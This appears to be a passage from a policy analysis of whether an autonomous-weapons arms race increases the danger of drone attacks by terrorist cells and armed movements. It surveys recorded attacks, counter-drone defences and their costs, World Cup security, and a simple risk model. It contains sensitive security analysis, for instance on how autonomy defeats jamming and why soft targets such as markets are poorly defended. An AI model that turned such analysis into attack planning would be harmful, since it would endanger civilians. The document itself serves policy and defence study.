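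Fishman argues that armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons because the weapons may aim badly, an expensive one that fails is a waste, and one that hits the wrong target causes political and moral trouble. Terrorists often care less about these problems, since they tend to attack soft targets with cheap weapons and many accept the deaths of people they did not mean to kill. Software that would fail at the front in Ukraine, where soldiers hide and jam signals, might therefore be good enough against civilians. Fishman adds that such groups could use freely available AI models and would not need the most capable ones.

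The two halves of this argument are in slight tension, because a weapon that often hits the wrong person isn't very selective. They are consistent when a group cares about what kind of person it kills, as one that hates an ethnic or religious minority might. They are less consistent for assassination, where killing the wrong person means failure. Fishman also acknowledges that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, and an erratic weapon would suit those groups badly.

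Autonomy might help a small group most by keeping its members out of danger. Groups without guided weapons have had to rely on ambushes and on followers willing to die, which limits whom they can recruit. Fishman expects AI to let people with little technical skill and less commitment carry out targeted violence. The danger he describes would therefore mostly mean more attempts and more successes, in the terms of Kempkey and colleagues, whereas the danger Aguirre describes would mean more deaths per attack.

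Autonomy could make small attacks more frequent and more successful, or it could make a very large attack possible, and either effect could account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small groups make ten attempts a year, that 20 per cent succeed and that each success kills five people, for a total of ten deaths a year. If autonomy doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 30 per cent, the toll would rise to 30 without any attack being larger than before. A 2 per cent yearly chance of one attack that killed 1,000 people would add the same 20 deaths on average. If both happened, a government that looked only at the worst case, or a police force that looked only at past attacks, would miss half of the added risk.

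Other researchers expect slower change. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, thinks AI will probably lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, while also giving the authorities better tools, but will not transform terrorism overnight. Fishman would accept some delay. He recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda made so little use of social media, which he says it was adopting in earnest three years later.

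### Attacks by movements that hold territory

The deadliest drone attacks by non-state groups have come from movements that closely resemble armies. On 4 December 2025, drones struck a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, a town in Sudan's South Kordofan state. The head of the World Health Organization said the attack killed 114 people, 63 of them children (UN News, 2025). The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect attributes the strikes to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army since April 2023. In September 2025, an RSF drone strike killed 75 people at a mosque in a displacement camp in Darfur, according to an aid group quoted in CBS News' *75 killed in Sudan displacement camp by RSF drone strike*.

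In October 2023, drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and the Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead. Nobody claimed responsibility, but suspicion fell on the insurgents who held the country's north-west at the time.

The RSF controls most of Darfur and runs its own administration there, so its record is weak evidence of what a cell could do. It is still relevant to Bogosian's point about walls, because people in Kalogi and Darfur died inside buildings. In Kalogi the attackers hit the hospital after people had carried the wounded there, so an hour of warning would not have been enough. Rescuers pulled bodies from the rubble of the mosque, which suggests a far heavier weapon than Aguirre's tiny drone could carry. Walls might still stop the kind of small drones a cell could afford in large numbers.

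State forces have done similar harm in the same war. In 2026 a strike near a market in West Kordofan killed 80 people, and a Sudanese rights group blamed the army, according to Arab News (*Drone strikes across Sudan kill more than 100*). The United Nations counted more than 1,100 people killed by drones from both sides in Sudan in the first half of 2026.

Drone attacks are also only part of the violence such movements commit. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks of every kind in the first 11 months of 2025. The mosque strike, the worst of the drone attacks described here from that period, caused less than 2 per cent of those deaths. A force with thousands of armed men can carry out massacres without drones, but a cell would need the technology to make up for its small numbers.

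Drone attacks elsewhere have become more frequent but are not nearly as deadly. Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that JNIM has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents in three years, and that the Islamic State's West African branch has carried out ten drone attacks since 2014. These groups often use drones in larger assaults by fighters on motorcycles and in vehicles, according to ACLED, so it is hard to tell how many deaths the drones add.

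Many of these attacks are as small as Fishman expects, though people still choose the targets. In Colombia most have hit police, army patrols and rival groups, as The Guardian reported, and they spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. In May 2026 a drone hit the family home of a Sudanese commander allied with the army and killed nine of his relatives, including two brothers. The attackers chose that particular house but were willing to kill whoever was inside. Members of the commander's militia blamed the RSF, according to Dawn's *Sudan drone strike kills nine relatives of militia chief* (2026).

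### Attacks and plots by cells and lone attackers

No lone attacker or cell seems to have killed even a dozen people with a drone. The activist who landed a drone on the Japanese prime minister's office in 2015 injured nobody, and the defectors who attacked President Maduro in 2018 failed to kill him. In 2019 police in Pennsylvania arrested a man who had planned to bomb his former girlfriend's house with a shop-bought drone, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

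In August 2026 a bus driver at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany kicked away a drone carrying explosives (Bavier and Seythal, 2026, *German bus driver kicked away drone carrying explosives from busy airport*). The drone was near Ukrainian cargo planes, and prosecutors opened a counterterrorism investigation. That month, The Week's *Leipzig drone explosives* described suspicion of Russia but no hard evidence. If Russia was behind it, the case belongs with attacks by states. It also bears on a side argument between Aguirre and Bogosian, who asked in 2020 whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks. The Homs and Leipzig cases both support Aguirre's view that drones make it easier to hide who is responsible.

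The most detailed allegations about a small group concern a plot to attack an Ultimate Fighting Championship event that President Trump hosted at the White House on 14 June 2026. Two days later, the Justice Department announced charges in *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* against five men who had allegedly planned to attack the event with explosive drones and then shoot people as they fled. A grand jury later indicted eight people. All have pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV's *How FBI Uncovered Plot To Attack Trump Event*, and one told police that he had never met the others and did not know their names.

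If the allegations are true, the group was ambitious but poorly equipped. A week before the UFC event, one defendant allegedly asked the others to help raise $1,300, which he said would pay for the drones and explosives. At Aguirre's rate, that would be enough to kill about three people. Another defendant had allegedly told the group that he had one drone and was working on more. However, Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said so many people could not have got that far without "some serious funding". The alleged messages refer to human drone operators, so the plan does not appear to have involved autonomous weapons.

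The plot came to light because the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called the police. A federal prosecutor said that what could have happened is "never going to be clear", though he thought someone would probably have driven to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot* (2026).

Lone attackers have killed far more people with vehicles than with drones. Besides the 86 deaths in Nice, CNN lists 12 at a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 and five in Stockholm in 2017. Most adults can already drive, so someone who only wants to kill strangers in a crowd has little reason to learn to fly a drone. Drones matter more for places a vehicle cannot reach, such as a guarded event or an airfield, and the White House and Leipzig cases fit that pattern.

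Nobody appears to have confirmed an attack in which a non-state group used autonomous targeting. In March 2026, Fishman was still writing about such attacks as being in the future, and the civilian deaths documented in Zaporizhzhia that July involved a Russian state weapon. An earlier case could have gone unnoticed, because a witness cannot see whether a pilot or a program chose the target. To find out, investigators would need to recover the drone's electronics, which they can seldom do in a war zone.

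Analysts disagree about how reassuring this record is. In *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, Ruberry (2026) cites analysts who say the global jihadist movement is fractured and cannot mount operations as sophisticated as those of 11 September 2001, but who consider the threat from new technologies equally dangerous. Kyunghyang Shinmun quotes the British technology journalist David Hambling as warning that extremist groups would be able to threaten targets in the United States from their own territory within a few years. No group has come close to that so far, and doing so would presumably require long-range drones of a kind that only movements with a sponsor have flown.

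### Why Aum Shinrikyo largely failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had advantages that few small groups will have. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. Its members included trained scientists, and most estimates put its assets at hundreds of millions of dollars. It owned compounds where it could work in private. Japanese police were slow to investigate it, partly because the law protected it as a religious organisation.

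Aum Shinrikyo achieved far less than it planned. The cult tried for years to make biological weapons, but its biological attacks killed nobody. It planned to manufacture about 1,000 Kalashnikov-type rifles and seems to have finished one. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and injured thousands more. That is serious harm, so Aum's record does not refute premise 4. But even with scientists, laboratories and years of preparation, Aum killed far fewer people than one man with a lorry did in Nice.

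The reasons were largely organisational. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned former members for a 2011 study, found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund its weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and judged them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, valued loyalty, and members had strong reasons not to bring him bad news. Secrecy kept the cult from seeking outside help. Its leaders ordered the Tokyo attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The arrests that followed ended the programme, so the cult could not learn from its mistakes and try again.

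Drones would have spared Aum some of this trouble. Aum had to make its weapons from scratch, while a group today can buy a working drone and legally practise with it. Software that works for one person also works for the next, whereas each person has to learn laboratory skills. The group would still need explosives, which governments control much more tightly than drones, and people who could work together for months without anyone revealing the plan.

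A larger group is more likely to be exposed because each extra member might talk or have a relative who calls the police. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of giving a plot away, a group of five would face about a 10 per cent chance of exposure, compared with about 66 per cent for a group of 54, the wider team that Lyammouri and Milnes estimated for the Azawad Liberation Front's attack in Mali. If autonomy let five people do the work of 54, it would make a large attack easier to hide as well as easier to carry out. A weapon that fits Aguirre's definition can be used by one person, without accomplices. But someone would still have to pay for, arm, store and move the 2,000 drones that his estimate implies for 1,000 deaths, and each of those jobs could involve more people or attract attention.

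## How well defences against drones work

Between 18 October 2023 and 7 February 2024, Iranian-backed militias launched about 115 drones at eight American bases in the Middle East. The brigade guarding the bases shot down 93 of them, although most of the soldiers involved were not air defence specialists. This success rate of about 80 per cent suggests that defences can cancel much of what small groups gain from autonomous weapons, at least where soldiers expect an attack. That counts against premise 5 of the 2015 argument, which is that defences will not cancel these gains.

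Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a Center for a New American Security study, call the result impressive but point out that the attacks were small. The drones usually came in ones and twos, and the largest attack was five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. The same success rate gives much less protection against a bigger attack. Defenders who stop each drone with 80 per cent probability will stop all five drones in a group only about one time in three (0.8^5), and will let through about five drones out of 25. The rate would probably also fall in a bigger attack, because the crews had to deal with drones one at a time.

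### Finding a drone and deciding that it is hostile

Defenders have to detect a drone, track it, decide whether it is hostile, choose how to stop it and check whether that worked. The soldiers in the Middle East took 30 seconds to two minutes to do all this by hand, but most of their radars gave less than a minute's warning. At al-Asad air base in Iraq, a newer radar with about three times the usual range helped them stop 39 drones in a row.

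Radar is the most important sensor, but older sets, designed to find fast jets at high altitude, often miss small, slow drones. Good radars are also too expensive to put everywhere. Microphones and cameras cost less. Ukraine has attached microphones to mobile phone masts to detect Shahed-type drones, so that gun crews can drive out to meet them. Cameras can show a drone's model but work poorly in fog or cloud. Most soldiers on both sides in Ukraine also carry a cheap receiver that detects the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but an autonomous drone that sends no signals would not set it off.

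Deciding that a drone is hostile can take longer than finding it. American rules at first required soldiers to confirm what a drone was from its appearance or signals, and in one early attack in Syria this took so long that the drone hit the base. The brigade then adopted a quicker test, treating anything as hostile if it flew towards a base at the height and speed of known enemy drones, in airspace where no American aircraft should have been. In Jordan, a radar detected the drone that killed three American soldiers, but the crew dismissed it as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or rubbish.

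### Jamming

Jamming uses no ammunition, and Pettyjohn and Campbell rate it among the most effective defences against commercial drones. A drone that loses its pilot's signal flies home or falls, and one that loses satellite navigation goes off course. Russian jamming of satellite signals kept most American-made drones from working properly in Ukraine. By mid-2025, more than half of FPV drones were being lost to jamming, according to reports from the front, though many of those were jammed by their own side.

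Jammers have a short range. To avoid jamming, both armies in Ukraine now steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, and Lyammouri and Milnes report that armed groups in the Sahel also have such drones. The cable limits how far a drone can fly and can get caught in trees. Software that guides the drone without an operator avoids both problems, which is why autonomy threatens jamming more than any other defence.

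Where the authorities have installed jammers, jamming currently works best against the ordinary commercial quadcopters that a cell is most likely to own.

### Guns, rockets and missiles

Guns can fire many rounds quickly and cheaply but only at short range. Rockets reach further, and the largest naval and ground-based missiles can hit a drone hundreds of miles from its target. The price per round rises steeply with range. The table compares Pettyjohn and Campbell's figures for what one round costs the American armed forces with the $400 price of an FPV drone.

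| Round | Price | FPV drones for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm cannon shell | $80 | 0.2 |
| Guided rocket (APKWS) | $24,900 | 62 |
| Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor | $126,500 | 316 |
| Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile | $480,000 | 1,200 |
| Patriot missile (PAC-3) | $4,187,000 | about 10,500 |

Even a gun can cost more to fire than the drone it destroys. A burst of 100 cannon shells would cost $8,000, 20 times as much as a $400 FPV drone.

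The brigade in the Middle East relied most on the Coyote. The brigade also tried prototypes that had easily beaten imitation drones in tests at home, but every prototype failed against real Iranian-made drones. This is a reason to discount trial results, including those that manufacturers publish, until somebody has used the equipment against an enemy.

At sea, interceptor missiles worked well, but they take years to replace. The United States shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones between November 2023 and January 2025. The International Institute for Strategic Studies counted 315 Houthi attacks on ships up to the end of 2024. Only 18 per cent caused damage, mainly to merchant vessels, and no American warship took a direct hit. Navy crews often fired two interceptors at each incoming missile in case the first failed. The navy spent more than a billion dollars on interceptors, and the navy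 secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". Crews later tried cheaper methods, such as a destroyer's main gun, and air force fighters began using guided rockets.

The war with Iran reduced American stocks further. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in October 2026 that the United States had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025 (summarised in Defense Daily, *Counter-UAS Top Innovation Priority For Commander Of Army Forces In Africa*). Armies also use interceptors against ballistic missiles, so drones account for only part of the loss.

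These cost ratios matter a great deal to an army facing thousands of drones, but much less to a state facing a cell with, say, twenty. Firing one Coyote at each of the twenty would cost about $2.5 million, which a rich government would willingly pay to protect a full stadium. The difficulty would be having the radar, the launcher and a trained crew already in place at the stadium the cell attacked.

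### Interceptor drones, lasers and microwaves

Ukrainian soldiers have rammed larger Russian surveillance drones with FPV drones, and by September 2025 Ukraine had developed at least five interceptor drones. An interceptor can wait in the air for an attack, but it has to be faster than its target. Most interceptors cost more than a simple rocket and less than a missile. Some catch the target in a net, which makes them more suitable for use above crowds.

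Laser and microwave weapons need only electricity to fire, so in principle they could keep firing as long as the power lasted. The United States spent $3.3 billion on them over ten years, but none had entered full service by September 2025. A laser has to stay on one drone until it burns through before turning to the next, and dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam. The US Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective.

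Microwave weapons disable the electronics of every small drone within a few kilometres. Pettyjohn and Campbell think only they can stop a large swarm all at once. They would be especially relevant to Russell's main fear, because a defender with a working microwave weapon could stop 1,000 drones at little more cost than stopping ten. However, the evidence is thin. The US Army tested one successfully during an exercise in the Philippines in May 2025, but Pettyjohn and Campbell want more tests under real conditions before the army buys many. A large airfield would need several. Any drones that survived would already be very close, and the pulse can damage friendly electronics.

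### Nets and shelters

Scharre said in 2017 that chicken wire could stop the drones in *Slaughterbots*, and this has proved fairly accurate. Russian and Ukrainian troops use nets and cages to catch attack drones before they explode. These are light and cheap, and they work the same way whether a pilot or a program is flying the drone. They help less against drones that drop explosives, and they need repairing after a hit. Bunkers protect people much better than nets and cages do, if people have enough warning to get inside. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that camouflage might confuse software that recognises targets by their appearance.

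Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that no single defence can defeat every kind of drone, so armies should combine several. If jamming, guns and nets each independently stopped 60 per cent of the drones that reached them, only 6.4 per cent would get through all three. If autonomy made jamming useless and changed nothing else, 16 per cent would get through, two and a half times as many, but guns and nets would still stop the other 84 per cent.

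### Why high interception rates tell little about small drones

The highest published interception rates are for large, long-range drones. By its air force's count, Ukraine at one point stopped more than 90 per cent of the Shahed-type drones Russia launched, but the share had fallen by mid-2025 as the barrages grew. In April 2024 the Israeli military said it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of the more than 300 drones and missiles Iran launched in one night. Defenders have an interest in reporting high rates, but the slight damage on the ground that night is consistent with the Israeli figure.

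Israel has had much more trouble with small drones. Crissy reported in August 2026 that Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures and that Hezbollah's FPV drones still threatened its soldiers in Lebanon. Israel had the same engineers and about the same budget for both problems, so small drones are probably harder to stop.

A Shahed may fly for hours, so allied radars and aircraft can track it across several countries, and each layer of defence has a separate chance to stop it. An FPV drone takes off a few kilometres from its target and arrives within minutes. It is also much smaller, so most air defence radars detect it late if at all, and heat-seeking missiles struggle to follow its electric motor, which gives off little heat. Interception rates against large drones therefore mainly reflect early warning and expensive missiles, and a small group's attack would be unlikely to give defenders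 that much warning.

The brigade's figure of 80 per cent is also a poor guide to small drones, because the militias mostly flew fixed-wing aircraft with ranges of hundreds of miles.

### Whether drones favour the attacker

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors argued that drones had not shifted the advantage to attackers or made weak forces equal to strong ones. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces to be effective. Attackers and defenders compete to find the enemy while staying hidden, and whichever side lacks the skill and equipment for this suffers heavy losses.

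Their argument has held up well for large drones. The Houthis shot down at least a dozen American Reapers over Yemen, and their own long-range drones mostly failed against American warships. Large drones have not transformed African governments' security either. Nigeria, Algeria and Ethiopia have bought the most, often sophisticated Turkish models, according to Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren’t the Solution to Africa’s Security Crises*.

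Small drones fit the argument less well. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2026), Allen finds that easier access to drones has given non-state forces an advantage, and recommends that African governments build layered defences. He told the Czech public news channel ČT24 (*Užívání dronů se šíří napříč bojišti*) that drones let insurgents attack well-guarded targets they could not reach before. In April 2026 FPV drones forced Russian paramilitaries to evacuate their bases in Kidal, in northern Mali, and the Malian army's Turkish combat drones could not prevent it.

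According to the same report, warring parties in Africa used drones in about 300 incidents three years ago and in more than 1,600 in 2026, while the number of victims rose from 700 to more than 9,000. These figures include attacks by governments, so they don't measure how well armies defend themselves against insurgents. But they suggest that attackers of all kinds have increased their use of drones faster than defenders have learned to stop them.

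The insurgents' advantage may owe as much to the weakness of their opponents as to the drones. allAfrica's *Sahel Militants Turn Civilian Drones Into Deadly Weapons* reported in July 2025 that the Sahel states lacked adequate means to detect and stop small drones. Mali's foreign minister said in November 2026 that the army's ability to adapt had become a "critical issue", according to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*. Calcara and colleagues expected armies without sensors or training to lose heavily. They could also argue that fighters on the ground supported the FPV drones in Mali, as their theory requires. But their claim that drones do little to narrow the gap between strong and weak looks harder to defend when a drone costing a few hundred dollars can threaten an air base worth millions.

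CSIS's *Countering Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) compares the arrival of small drones with that of mortars and anti-tank missiles. Both of these cheap weapons killed a great many soldiers and forced armies to change how they moved and sheltered, but neither made defence impossible. The same may be true of drones, although they now improve every few months, which mortars did not.

A crowd at a market does not hide, has no sensors to detect drones and has nobody to shoot them down, so an attacker who would fail against an army might still succeed there.

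### From a battlefield to a city

Even in Ukraine, where everyone expects attacks, there was still no good single solution to drones by July 2025. Defending a city in peacetime is harder in most respects, because few people are on alert and those who are may be forbidden by law to act. Pettyjohn and Campbell left the American homeland out of their study because so many agencies and legal limits are involved.

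A city has fewer military sensors than a battlefield and far more harmless drones. The brigade's quick test for hostile drones would fail above a park where estate agents, hobbyists and television crews all fly them. Tall buildings block radar and cameras, and traffic noise covers the sound of a drone's motor. A police officer who sees an unknown drone over a concert may have only seconds to judge whether it is a threat.

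Stopping a drone can cause harm too. Bullets that miss can hit people on the ground, and a drone that falls into a crowd may injure people even if it carries no explosives. Jamming can disrupt other people's radio signals, and microwaves can damage unrelated electronics. Soldiers accept such risks when the alternative is a direct hit on their base, but police could seldom justify them for a drone that is almost certainly harmless.

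Because of these dangers, US law restricts who can bring down a drone. In mid-2025 only four federal departments had clear legal authority to do so, and local police who spotted a drone usually had to call another agency. The government expanded local powers to jam and intercept drones before the 2026 football World Cup (Gulf News, *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup*, 2026).

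City defenders have some advantages over soldiers at the front. They face a handful of drones instead of thousands, probably flown by people with little practice. They can restrict flights around an event in advance, and they can send officers to look for the pilot, who on a battlefield would be behind enemy lines. All of these advantages depend on knowing which places to protect. A government that can defend a stadium during a final still cannot put defences at every market, school and place of worship in the country.

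### What the World Cup showed

The United States put counter-drone equipment at all 78 World Cup matches it hosted, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). The effort cost several hundred million dollars. A low estimate of $300 million works out to nearly $4 million per match, although the money also covered other sites and much of the equipment will be useful again at the 2028 Olympics. The Federal Aviation Administration set nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions around stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training grounds, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe*.

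No drone attack succeeded at the World Cup. Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones, an average of about 20 per match, ignoring other sites. By comparison, the 2024 Paris Olympics had more than 350 incursions and 81 arrests.

The authorities seized a little under half of the drones they detected. This share is not comparable to the brigade's 80 per cent interception rate, because the official releases count unauthorised drones rather than attacks. Most of the pilots were probably fans or hobbyists who ignored the rules or did not know them, and a person who wants to film a stadium will land when an officer asks. The share also leaves out the drones that the sensors missed, which nobody can count. The absence of attacks is weak evidence that the defences worked,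 since drone attacks on sports events were already very rare.

The figures show how hard it would be to pick out a real attacker. If one of the 1,600 drones had carried explosives, and officials had wrongly judged 1 per cent of the others dangerous, they would have had about 16 false alarms for one real threat. That error rate is tolerable if officials respond by confiscating drones, but not if they open fire above a crowd. The Transportation Department says officials treated each unauthorised drone as a potential threat. This was practical because they could do so without force.

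Much of the work seems to have been ordinary policing. By late June officials had counted 1,139 detections and more than 300 drones neutralised, and the FBI had seized more than 500. If the counts are comparable, the FBI seized around 200 drones that had not been neutralised, most likely because officers found the pilots. The Transportation Department says teams of federal and local staff at the venues responded to unauthorised flights. Such teams would be much less useful against an autonomous drone, because its owner could be in another city by the time it took off.

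### Stopping an attack before the drone takes off

An army can bomb an armed group's drones before they are launched. The United States intensified its strikes on Yemen in March 2025, and a month later its military reported that Houthi drone attacks had fallen by 55 per cent. But the Houthis were attacking again by 2026. A government also cannot use air strikes against a group that keeps its drones in a flat in one of the government's own cities.

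Governments can also try to cut off the supply. On 24 November 2026 customs officers in Burkina Faso announced the seizure of 181 smuggled drones, along with military equipment and satellite terminals, according to the Arabic-language Asharq Al-Awsat's *تكنولوجيا السلاح... في قبضة «الإرهاب»*. The whole haul was worth only about €122,000, but its loss could matter more than its price to a group that struggles to get drones. Lyammouri and Milnes think the Azawad Liberation Front needed almost exactly that many drones for practice before its attack with 25. Customs did not say who the seized drones were for, and its director said some were models for filming, farming and surveying.

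Such seizures can achieve only so much because the supply chain overlaps with legitimate trade. Taiwo Adebayo of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, interviewed 17 people about the Islamic State's West African branch, including former fighters and intelligence officers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«داعش» في نيجيريا طوّر برنامجاً تكنولوجياً متقدماً* reports that he traced the group's suppliers to Lagos, Kano and Dubai and found that they often worked through lawful businesses, which makes them hard for the government to isolate. He recommends going after the group's money as well as its suppliers and making better use of what former insurgents know. Some African analysts would also regulate the sale of civilian drones. That might slow a movement that needs hundreds of drones, but it would hardly affect a small cell that can buy the five it needs one at a time.

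Explosives are a better target for controls than drones, because few people have an innocent reason to own explosives. Most countries license them. The European Union also bars the public from buying some of the chemicals used in home-made explosives, and requires shops to report suspicious purchases. People who make their own often fail. When JNIM dropped two home-made bombs on a rival militia in September 2023, neither exploded. By 2026 it was killing people with explosives, so a movement with territory and time can overcome this obstacle. A cell can't practise as easily, because a test explosion is likely to bring the police.

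Controls on explosives also work equally well against piloted and autonomous drones, whereas jammers don't work against drones that need no signal. Better software makes a drone more likely to reach its target, but a small drone that carries nothing dangerous can do little harm when it arrives. The controls offer less protection in countries where military munitions are plentiful, and after a war some of those munitions may cross borders with the fighters.

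Intelligence and policing are the defences most likely to have stopped a serious attack in a rich country. If the charges over the White House event in June 2026 are true, a mother's call to the police ended a plot that the technology at the site might not have stopped. Because investigators found the suspects first, they did not need to tell a hostile drone from a harmless one. The Berlin Memorandum, which makes more than two dozen recommendations for countering terrorists' use of drones, advises governments to include drones in their routine threat assessments and to learn from attacks elsewhere, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons*.

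Nobody can calculate a success rate for policing, because the plots that police miss become known only if someone carries them out. Policing also depends on plotters leaving traces, and a lone attacker who already has what he needs leaves very few.

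## How the answer changes with the expected strength of defences

Let q be the chance that a small group obtains usable autonomous weapons in a given year, and let e be the share of its attack that defences stop. A share 1 − e gets through, so the yearly risk is proportional to q(1 − e). An arms race may raise q by making weapons cheap and plentiful, and may raise e by funding defences. It increases the risk only if q(1 − e) is higher with the race than without it.

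In an invented example without a race, q is 10 per cent, e is 50 per cent, and an attack that met no defences would kill 100 people. Small groups would kill five people a year on average (0.10 × 0.50 × 100). If a race raises q to 15 per cent and e stays at 50 per cent, the average rises to 7.5. The race makes people safer only if it also raises e above two thirds, the level at which the average returns to five.

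The same calculation works for other starting points. A race that multiplies q by 1.5 does no net harm if the share of the attack that gets through falls by a third.

| Share stopped without a race | Deaths a year without a race | Deaths a year with a race and the same defences | Share that defences must stop to cancel the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 67% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 93% |
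| 99% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 99.3% |

With unchanged defences, the race raises the number of deaths by half in every row. That is five extra deaths a year if defences stop nothing, but one every 20 years if they stop 99 per cent. Two people could agree on premises 1 to 3 and still disagree a hundredfold about how many deaths the race causes. Much of the dispute between Russell and Scharre is of this kind. If defences did no better than the 1.5 per cent that Russell and his co-authors gave for the Blitz, the race in this example would cause almost five extra deaths a year. Scharre expects countermeasures to work much better than that, which would make the number much smaller.

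The share of drones stopped is the wrong measure for attacks that need only one drone to get through, such as an assassination attempt with twenty drones. If defences have an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping each drone, at least one will almost certainly arrive, and raising that chance to two thirds makes practically no difference. Defences would have to stop about 95 per cent of the drones to cancel the same rise in q.

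### What the formula leaves out

Kempkey and colleagues split the risk into attempts, success and severity. Defences can lower the success rate by foiling an attack completely, or lower the severity by stopping some of the drones. The formula above combines both effects in e. It also includes a group's skill only implicitly, in the word "usable", while in their model skill is part of the success rate.

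One difficulty with their model is their view that training in a war zone is unlikely to lead to more attempts. A study described in *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, gives some reason to doubt this. Among nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, attacks became more frequent as groups grew in size and experience, although each attack was no deadlier. But bigger groups have more people to carry out attacks, so the study does not show that skill alone leads to more attempts.

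Both models multiply their terms as if they were independent. Kempkey and colleagues say they do not model how different causes reinforce each other, and they warn that they may count the spread of AI more than once because it contributes to several causes. More fundamentally, attackers choose their targets after seeing the defences. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that analysts can't simply multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence when they face an intelligent adversary. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) had already criticised methods built on that formula, which the department used to decide which infrastructure to protect.

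Suppose a stadium's defences stop 90 per cent of an attack and a market's stop 10 per cent. If groups picked between the two at random, e would average 50 per cent, as in the example above. But a group that can see the difference will pick the market, so e is 10 per cent and the average toll without a race is nine deaths a year instead of five. Spending more on the stadium's defences would raise the average strength of defences across the two sites without preventing any deaths.

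Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, call this risk transfer, meaning that deterring an attack on one target can increase the danger to another. It makes defences look more effective than they are. But some groups give up altogether when they see strong defences. *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism* therefore counts three benefits of a countermeasure: fewer attempts, a better chance of detecting an attack, and milder consequences. In the invented example, if visible defences led a third of the groups to drop their plans, q would fall from 15 per cent back to 10, and the race would do no net harm even if e never changed.

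The National Research Council recommended exploring game theory and other methods that account for how attackers respond. But according to *Danger Zone*, game-theoretic models often assume that both sides are fully rational and have complete information, which is rarely true of terrorists or the people trying to stop them. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events which have never happened. That problem applies here, because no one has yet confirmed an attack by a small group using autonomous weapons. Analysts can use the formula to find which assumptions matter most, but not to estimate the values to put into it.

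### How racing changes the defences

Armies that race to build drones also have to defend against their rivals' drones. About a quarter of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request was for countering unmanned systems. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum by Hegseth, tells each service that develops drones to set up teams that work out, at the same time, how to defeat them. Without a race, governments would probably learn less about stopping drones, and learn it later.

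Captured weapons can help defenders as well as attackers, because an army that takes a drone apart to copy it also learns how to stop it. Kempkey and colleagues report that the United States took apart an Iranian Shahed drone and built its own version, and that analysts fear Iran could do the same with American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

But this knowledge may never help protect public places. Armies buy defences for their own bases, ships and soldiers, and many of these defences are too expensive for a town or too dangerous to use above a crowd. If an arms race makes bases much safer but public places only slightly safer, groups that can choose their targets will prefer to attack public places, and the value of e that matters for small groups will barely change.

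Work on defences can also help attackers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up offence and shift the balance between the two unpredictably. Its example is software that finds security flaws, which attackers can use as well as defenders. Drones pose a similar problem, because an interceptor needs some of the same software as an attack drone to find and hit a moving target.

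Jamming is the clearest case of a defence that changes the threat. When one army jams the radio signals that its enemy's drones need, the enemy has a reason to buy drones that can finish an attack without them. As more drones work this way, jamming stops fewer of them, and the first army has to spend more on guns, nets and interceptors. Kempkey and colleagues note that in Ukraine both sides have developed autonomy and electronic countermeasures together, and that the war has cut development time from years to months.

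Jamming is also among the cheapest ways to protect a public event, and a police force would find jamming harder to replace than an army would. *Dual-Stage Safe Herding Framework for Adversarial Attacker in Dynamic Environment* (2025) proposes that defending drones steer an autonomous intruder towards a safe area, which would suit a city better than shooting it down. But cities already have some jammers and would have to buy, test and learn to use a replacement.

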